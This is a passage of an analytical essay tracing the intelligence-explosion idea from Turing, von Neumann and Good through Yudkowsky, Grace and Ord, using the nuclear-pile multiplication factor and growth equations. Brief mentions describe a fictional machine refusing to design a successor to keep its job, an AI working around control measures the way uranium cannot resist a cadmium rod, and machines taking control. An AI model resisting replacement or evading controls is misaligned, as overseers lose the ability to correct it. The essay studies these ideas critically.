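Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious point, aimed mainly at intellectuals who feared for their own standing. He notes that Turing had already compared machines with a rival animal species in a 1948 report, where he called the theoretical possibility of such a rival "indisputable". That makes it hard to treat the 1951 version as a passing joke. Turing could well have been mocking frightened people while believing that machines would overtake them. But even if he meant every word, the talks show what he expected of machines in 1951, not that his 1950 paragraph describes a growing mind.

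### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann gave his lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and it appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He considered automata that float among a supply of simple parts and build other automata out of them. He wanted to know what happens to their "complication", by which he meant the difficulty of the things an object can do.

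Living things have descended from much simpler ancestors, so complication can rise over generations. This seemed to conflict with what was known about machines. A machine tool is more complicated than what it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for putting it together, which suggests that complication must fall with each generation.

Von Neumann concluded that both are right, on different sides of a threshold. He said "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, synthesis can become explosive "if properly arranged", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. He measured size by the number of parts and guessed that the threshold was in the millions.

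Von Neumann's comparison is closer to an intelligence explosion than anything in Turing's paragraph, because the things that multiply are machines that can build machines. Passing the threshold changes what each generation can do as well as how many machines there are. The comparison also gives "size" a meaning, which Turing's does not. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann was interested in reproduction and evolution as a way to get automata complex enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems.

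He also sketched how a machine could build something more complicated than itself. One unit, A, builds any automaton from a description of it. A second, B, copies descriptions. A third, C, has B make two copies of a description, has A build from one, and then attaches the other to the new automaton. If the description is of A, B and C together, the machine reproduces itself. If the description also includes another automaton, D, the offspring has a D that its parent lacked.

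However, the sketch describes something weaker than "explosive" suggests. The extra complication was already in the description, which von Neumann admitted is as complex as the thing it describes. New complication could come only from random changes to the description, and a change to A, B or C leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Later generations inherit a change to D, but D takes no part in building them. For an intelligence explosion, the improvements would have to make the machine better at producing further improvements. That could happen if D designed machines, but von Neumann did not discuss that case in the lecture. He also left open whether automata could evolve into more efficient types, because he thought "efficiency" first needed a clearer definition.

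## How do arguments for an intelligence explosion use the pile?

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, does not use the pile. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

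The argument for the step from the first machine to the second is fairly strong. People designed the first machine, so if it is far better at design than people, it should be able to improve on itself. But an explosion needs the improvements to continue, and Good gives no reason to think they would. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The next two machines score 115 and 117.5, and none ever reaches 120. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says it could, but there is no explosion. Measured in points of improvement, k is 0.5.

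Good was more concerned with people who missed the idea. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, but he answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

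I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't count against his argument, which is about what would happen after someone built one.

### Did Good get the idea from Turing?

Good came closest to the pile analogy in an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he had given at IBM in December 1958. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. In the next paragraph he guessed that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near "the critical size". If so, the time between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He favoured work on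 simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good probably used "critical size" to mean a number of components, since he had just been discussing the number of neurons in the brain. The phrase is also a term from nuclear physics, but he does not mention a pile here. His critical size is the point at which a machine becomes useful, and he doesn't say that improvements die away below it.

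Good had the background to make Turing's comparison. He was Turing's wartime colleague, and in 1949 he published a paper on the number of individuals in a cascade process, which is the mathematics of neutrons in a pile. In 1965 he used the phrase "cerebral atomic reactor" to describe how a central region of the brain might keep the activity of the cortex in check, much as control rods do in a reactor. He also cited his work on cascades there when he compared groups of active neurons to the large molecules that form in a polymer. But he did not apply either idea to machines that design machines.

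Neither the 1959 lecture nor the 1965 paper lists anything by Turing in its references. On the intelligence explosion, Good cites only his own earlier work. The oldest item is a 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, one of the people Turing was answering when he discussed Lovelace. This suggests that Good was thinking about the subject within a year or so of Turing's paper. The two men could easily have talked about it, but nothing in these documents shows that the pile passage influenced Good. Von Neumann can't have taken his "critical size" from Turing's paper, since his lecture came first.

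Later writers on AI risk who cite Turing as a forerunner tend to use his 1951 lecture on machines taking control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) credits that lecture with the idea of a rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover, and dates the intelligence explosion to Good in 1959. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also cite the lecture in their 2025 paper on superintelligence. Hodges and Gonçalves draw on the pile passage, but they are writing mainly about Turing. There is therefore little evidence linking the passage to modern arguments. This isn't surprising, because after 1945 anyone who wanted an example of a process that feeds itself could think of a nuclear chain reaction without having read Turing.

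### The Chicago pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has made more use of the pile than any other writer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he takes it from Fermi's experiment and mentions Turing in the opening pages only as Good's colleague.

Fermi's group built their pile in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. As his group added layer 57, they kept the reaction down with wooden rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they drew one rod out, six inches at a time. Each time, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, as it should in a sub-critical pile with a steady supply of stray neutrons. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the number would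 keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

The value of k was then 1.0006. The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, released by the later breakdown of fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, came directly from fission and gave the pile a k of only 0.9946, so it could not sustain a reaction without the delayed ones. Yudkowsky writes that if prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

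At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. A doubling every two minutes means each generation took about a tenth of a second on average, while a doubling every tenth of a second means each took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Since k is the same in both cases, the difference in speed comes entirely from the time between generations.

Yudkowsky had already told this story in a 2008 book chapter, where he applied the factor to improvements in an AI. He wrote that there is a huge difference between a self-improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. That is true if the process runs long enough, but after 1,000 generations the second would be producing only about 3.3 times as many improvements as the first. If a generation took a month, nobody would notice the difference for years.

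### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses k loosely for the return an AI gets from using its improvements to look for more. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who says Good's argument needs an increase in a system's intelligence to produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, each further gain in performance needs many times more computing power than the last, so the benefit grows only as the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gets back about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If it adds those 6.9 units to its work, the return rises by only about 0.1%. Someone might build an AI as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than a single copy would, and it would be cheaper to employ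 people.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and people already reinvest their discoveries in it. AI would speed up this growth gradually, because any one system would be small compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

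The third possibility is an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 even without the slow returns. People have used farming, science and computers to make further discoveries, but they could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky adds that evolution doesn't seem to have needed longer and longer to produce each large gain in human ancestors' intelligence, though he calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

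In this third case, the distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons has a counterpart in AI. Building a chip factory pays off slowly, like a delayed neutron, while rewriting software or buying time on more servers can pay off quickly. An AI becomes "prompt critical" if the quick improvements are enough to sustain the process. (Yudkowsky calls a k just above 1 "critical" and keeps "supercritical" for a prompt k well above 1, though both are super-critical in the ordinary sense.)

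However, the three cases mix how large the returns are with how soon they arrive. If each improvement led to an average of 1.05 more a day later, after a year each round would produce about 54 million times as many improvements as the first. If each led to 2 more a year later, the number would only double in that time. An explosion therefore doesn't need a k far above 1 if the generations are short enough.

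### How much weight can the comparison bear?

Writing in 2013, Yudkowsky uses the pile to introduce a simple process before a more complicated one. He notes in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that "no argument by analogy is intended". His evidence about the size of the returns comes from human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs. He also points out that bricks of uranium do not try to push a cadmium rod back out, or rearrange themselves so that the rod absorbs fewer neutrons. An AI might well find a way around an obstacle, so he thinks its growth has more in common with economics than with physics.

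*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies more on the comparison. It argues that stacking up an AI's abilities is dangerous when nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood neutrons. High-school dropouts had stacked the pile's bricks, and it stood under a stadium in a large city with no containment building. But the experiment went as planned because Fermi had worked out the rules in advance. The neutrons increased about 16,000-fold, as he knew they would. He also knew not to raise k by another 0.65% or so, because prompt neutrons alone could then have sustained the reaction.

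It admits that Fermi could have been wrong, as physicists later were about the Castle Bravo bomb. They expected only one of the bomb's two kinds of lithium to contribute to the explosion, but both did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

The point about understanding is a good one even if AI doesn't resemble uranium. If a process may have a dangerous threshold and nobody knows where it is, that is a reason for caution. But the narrow margin is a fact about uranium, and AI may not share it. Suppose that each improvement to an AI leads to 1.2 more on average, and that 30% of those have to wait for new chips. The quick improvements alone have a k of 0.84, so the process can grow only at the pace of the slow ones. The total k would have to reach about 1.43 before the quick ones could sustain the process on their own, which leaves a far wider margin than Fermi had.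 We don't know the real proportions, and they could be worse than these.

The history of nuclear weapons can make the comparison seem stronger than it is. In 1940 no one had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this jump came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones and had almost nothing to do with the sudden start of a pile. Nuclear reactions release energy on a completely different scale, with nothing available in between, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

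Grace argues that the jump didn't depend on the need for a critical mass, though someone might object that this need caused it by ruling out small, feeble nuclear weapons. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, so even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually from then until 1945, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. She concludes that the history of the bomb gives us no reason to expect AI to set off a chain reaction of improvements, though she doesn't deny that it might.

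### Two different thresholds

Recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation in place of the pile. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses them in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If A is an AI's capability, the usual assumption is that

rate of growth of A = c × A^r,

where c is a constant. (Ord writes it as k, but it isn't a multiplication factor.) The exponent r says how strongly present capability affects the speed of further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than any exponential, and if r is above 1, it is faster.

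One way to estimate r comes from an economic model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Two things hold research back in this model. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a number β measures how quickly this happens. Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that A is their efficiency, meaning the amount of research they can do with a given amount of computing power. Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. If the computing power stays fixed, the exponent works out as

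r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the table below, λ is 0.7, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and only β differs between the rows.

| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
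| 0.7 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

In the last row, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and takes a singularity to mean that the model must stop being accurate before it is reached. He also notes that the model describes AI becoming cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so he treats it as something like a lower bound on what might happen.

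The threshold r = 1 is different from k = 1, which determines only whether a process can sustain itself. If k stays at 1.2 and the time between rounds doesn't change, the number of new improvements grows by 20% every round. This process is super-critical, but it grows no faster than exponentially.

Conversely, growth in the first row of the table is slower than exponential but never stops, because an improvement to an AI remains and helps with all later research, whereas a neutron disappears when it causes a fission. The equation therefore has no equivalent of a reaction that dies away.

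Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, successive doublings take roughly 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. Their total still grows without limit, so capability is always finite. Ord considers this a narrow possibility within the standard model, because a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could rule it out.

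A singularity becomes less likely once we account for the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI to its improved successor. The standard equation leaves this out, so in it every improvement speeds up research immediately. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements can't make capability infinite, however large they are. A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

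Ord therefore thinks a singularity is less likely than recent economic models suggest, and expects that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when the generation time could shrink no further. Growth could still be enormous before then. In Yudkowsky's account, an explosion requires an AI to find large improvements that do not have to wait for new factories, and the process fizzles if those improvements run out quickly. Which of these happens would depend largely on the size of β and the shortest possible generation time, and the atomic-pile analogy provides no estimate of either.
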